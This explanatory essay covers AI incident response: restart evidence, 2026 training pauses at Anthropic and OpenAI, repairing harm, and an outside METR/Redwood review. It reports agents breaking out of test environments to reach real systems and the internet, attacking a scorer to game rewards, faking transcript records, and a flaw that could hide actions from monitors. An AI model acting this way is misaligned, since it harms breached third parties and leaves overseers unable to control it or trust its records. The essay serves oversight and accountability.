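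Whoever approves a restart should have to write down a reason for dismissing each open warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, and each flagged environment had to pass a new certification before it could return to training. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

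### How many clean trials are enough

If a system does harm once in 1,000 uses, a single test of the unrepaired system will come back clean 99.9% of the time. For a harm rate p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the team needs about 3/p trials, all clean, because that many trials brings the chance down to 5%.

| Clean trials in a row | Chance of this result if the rate is still 1 in 1,000 | Rates it rules out with 95% confidence |
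|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | Above 95% |
| 100 | 90% | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Above 0.1% |

If one harmful output appears, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no other harmful outputs, to reach the same conclusion. It can't discard the failed batch and start again, because a team that runs new batches of 3,000 trials until one is clean has about an even chance of passing an unrepaired system within 14 batches.

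Whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on the service. At 1 million answers a day, a rate just below that still means almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. Testing the riskiest requests provides more information per test. If the pharmacy chatbot used to get one dose question in 50 wrong, 150 dose questions answered without an error rule out the old rate, and 1,500 show that the error rate has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was.

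The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one prompt 3,000 times tests only that prompt, and running 3,000 prompts on one quiet server would have missed Anthropic's routing error of 2025. If reviewers overlook half of the harmful outputs, the team needs twice as many trials. The formula is also unreliable for an agent that searches for weaknesses, because the agent may learn from a thousand failed attempts what to try next.

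Some of the evidence therefore has to come from live use, during the watch period that Microsoft recommends after each fix. A staged restart limits the damage if the fix has failed. Suppose the service with 1 million daily answers sends 1% of its traffic to the repaired version. If the harm persists at 1 in 1,000, that version gives ten harmful answers a day, compared with 1,000 if it handled all the traffic. Reviewers who read 3,000 of its answers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

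### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026. The stopped work included some reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

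| What stopped | For how long | What the company did or required first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated | New practices for testing partners | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: its own hacking tests | "Briefly" | Real-time blocking, a search of past runs, stronger isolation | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL | Several weeks | Real-time blocking adapted to training | Most RL resumed by 31 August; some environments still paused |
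| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | Two weeks, by 18 August | Hardened environments, wider monitoring | Resumed on a smaller scale |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs | Resumed; some small experiments still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Attacks by its own agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Resumed on 1 October |

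None of the announcements gives a number that the results had to meet. OpenAI's August condition for its largest run was to "establish more evidence of alignment", which leaves the company free to decide how much is enough.

Anthropic's requirements for its partners are easier to check. Before a test, the model must try to escape the test environment under close supervision and without internet access, and the partner must confirm that every task can be solved. Prompts must forbid the model from using the internet rather than claim that it has no access. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet, and Claude may have continued to believe that real systems were simulated. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution. Anthropic added it after earlier audits gave no warning of misalignment this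 severe.

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed the large run in August, a model in training reached the internet and OpenAI paused again. The monitoring had worked, so the restart met the third test but not the second. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments during the August pause, but that exercise evidently left some weaknesses in place.

The next round of attacks found many more weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this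 does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

Outsiders had no chance to question either company's evidence before training resumed. Anthropic had already resumed most of its paused training when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause, and the company gave no date for resuming the rest. OpenAI restarted training in October and announced it three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. As of December 2026,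 the case for the October restart still depends largely on OpenAI's word.

### Repairing the harm already done

After a restart, the company still has to find the people the system harmed, tell them, correct any decisions about them and compensate them.

Victims may not know that anything happened. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations may in turn need to identify other victims. In July, OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file from one Hugging Face user's account and copied some private data into public repositories, so warning Hugging Face alone was not enough.

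Records of who used a system are often incomplete, but records of the consequences may be more complete. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example discovers its chatbot's error after 12 weeks. The chatbot has wrongly turned away 20 people a day, or 1,680 in all. The office keeps conversations for only 30 days, so it has no record of 1,080 of these people, and some of the other 600 never gave their names. But its payment files list 2,500 part-time workers who qualify for the supplement and have not applied. If everyone the chatbot misled is on that list, the office can reach them all by contacting everyone on it. The other 820 people did not apply for some other reason, and telling them about the supplement does no harm.

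The letter should say plainly that the office gave wrong information, and should ask as little of the reader as possible. Someone who was told they don't qualify may ignore an invitation to apply, so the office should open the claims itself and follow up by phone. It shouldn't demand proof of a conversation that it has deleted. Robodebt made people disprove the government's own mistake, and a repair scheme can easily do the same. If nobody knows when the chatbot misled someone, the office should assume an early date.

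After the office corrects the claims, it still needs special authority to pay about $400,000 that falls outside the four-week limit on back payments. Some people may also have borrowed money or fallen behind on rent, and they need a way to claim for that. The incident should stay open until this work is finished. The number of people paid, such as 1,300 of an estimated 1,680, is a more useful measure of recovery than the chatbot's uptime.

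When the harm is medical, warning people should come before compensating them. The pharmacy chain should contact parents who may still be giving the wrong dose, and put notices in its shops for those it can't identify.

### Reviewing the response

A review of ongoing harm has to start from when the harm began, which is often uncertain and may be much earlier than the first alert, where outage reviews usually start. The first complaint gives only the latest date the harm could have begun. Investigators can run the tests they developed during the incident on older outputs, then report that the harm began between the last good result and the first bad one.

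The date of onset also depends on which event reviewers count as the beginning. OpenAI's chronology of the July incident includes at least four possible starting points: 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared server; 12 May, when one left a message there; 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights; and 8 July, when they reached the internet from the rebuilt server. Reviewers who start from 8 July will mostly find technical weaknesses. Starting in the spring will also lead them to ask why nobody treated the agents' behaviour as a warning.

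The next step is to measure every interval, list the signals that people saw and estimate how much harm followed each one. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives 20 wrong doses a day:

| Date | Signal | Response | Wrong doses from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The supplier updates the model | Nobody tests dose questions | 220 |
| 6 March | A parent complains | Customer service apologises and closes the case | 160 |
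| 10 March | A pharmacist reports an error | A manager asks for more examples | 80 |
| 13 March | A second pharmacist reports one | The manager escalates | 20 |
| 14 March | The on-call pharmacist reviews both reports | The chain switches off dose answers | 0 |

If the pharmacist's report counts as detection, it took seven days to detect the problem and four more to decide to switch off the answers. Switching them off took minutes, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference.

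The figures in the last column overlap, so they should not be added together. They also don't show what a sensible person would have done at the time. If the chain receives 40 vague complaints about doses a month and most are unfounded, nobody could reasonably switch off the chatbot after each one. It would be better to send every such complaint to a pharmacist the same day, which would take a few minutes per complaint and might have prevented most of the 160 errors.

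Each change needs an owner, a deadline and a test. For example, the head of customer service might have until 1 April to redirect the complaints, and a colleague would submit a fake complaint on 2 April to see where it goes. In its August report, OpenAI promises many changes to its incident response but gives no owners or completion dates for the unfinished ones. It may track these internally, but outsiders can't tell whether the work is late.

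### Blameless review and people with authority

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that people did what seemed reasonable with the information they had, and look for the conditions that made a mistake likely. Punishing the technician who missed one of Knight Capital's eight servers would have taught colleagues to hide their mistakes, while having a second person check each server would probably have caught the error. Staff who expect blame will also wait until they are certain of a problem before escalating it.

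But blameless language can protect people who had time, authority and a clear warning. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers had advised that its method did not fit the law. Writing only that "the approval process did not surface legal concerns" in a review would hide that particular officials knew of the advice and went ahead.

If someone made a slip under pressure, the review can describe their role and leave out their name. If someone accepted a known risk on behalf of other people, the review should record who made the decision, what warnings they had seen and what reasons they gave. Any discipline belongs in a separate process, so that witnesses can still speak freely to the reviewers.

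OpenAI's report on the July incident leaves out who approved the restart. It says that on-call staff advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run. The decision to restart the tests ten days later was more consequential, but the report says only that they "resumed".

### The METR and Redwood Research review

A company that reviews its own incident chooses which decisions to describe, which is one reason to bring in outside reviewers. OpenAI gave two people from METR and one from Redwood Research access to records of the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access and findings.

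The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They objected that these were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much broader set. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

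The extra time let the reviewers correct some early mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, but it was part of an agent's name, and they would have missed this in a two-day review.

OpenAI's report presents the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the correct final answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. Fixing the broken tasks might have helped more, since OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved.

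The second finding is that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples were small and obvious tests, though METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked transcripts unless the graders and monitors read different records from the ones METR received. Future investigators should keep logs where the agent can't reach them and compare them with independent records such as network traffic.

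The review had substantial limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The reviewers could not run the main model, which OpenAI says was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that every important removal is disclosed there.

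There was also too much material to read, so the reviewers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied, but doubts that it would have noticed if they had.

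METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any reviewer who needs an invitation will face this problem. Government air accident investigators can demand evidence and publish without the airline's consent, but AI has no equivalent yet.

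Even a voluntary review could give investigators more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In its review of the July incident, METR had the interviews from the start but didn't receive most of the transcripts until its third visit, in mid-August.

### An unchecked claim about monitoring

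METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work.

The claim is plausible, since the agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, but it is untested. OpenAI built the system with hindsight, and replaying old transcripts can't show what the agents would have done if they had known about the monitor. Many agents tried to falsify records because they thought an automatic scorer would read those records, so they might have tried to deceive a monitor too.

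In a fair test, outsiders would run a fixed version of the monitoring system on the July records, mixed with several weeks of ordinary hacking tests, and on other incidents its developers had never seen. They would count false alarms as well as early warnings. An alert a day early would have been much less likely to stop the run if the system had also paged staff about 50 harmless tests that week.
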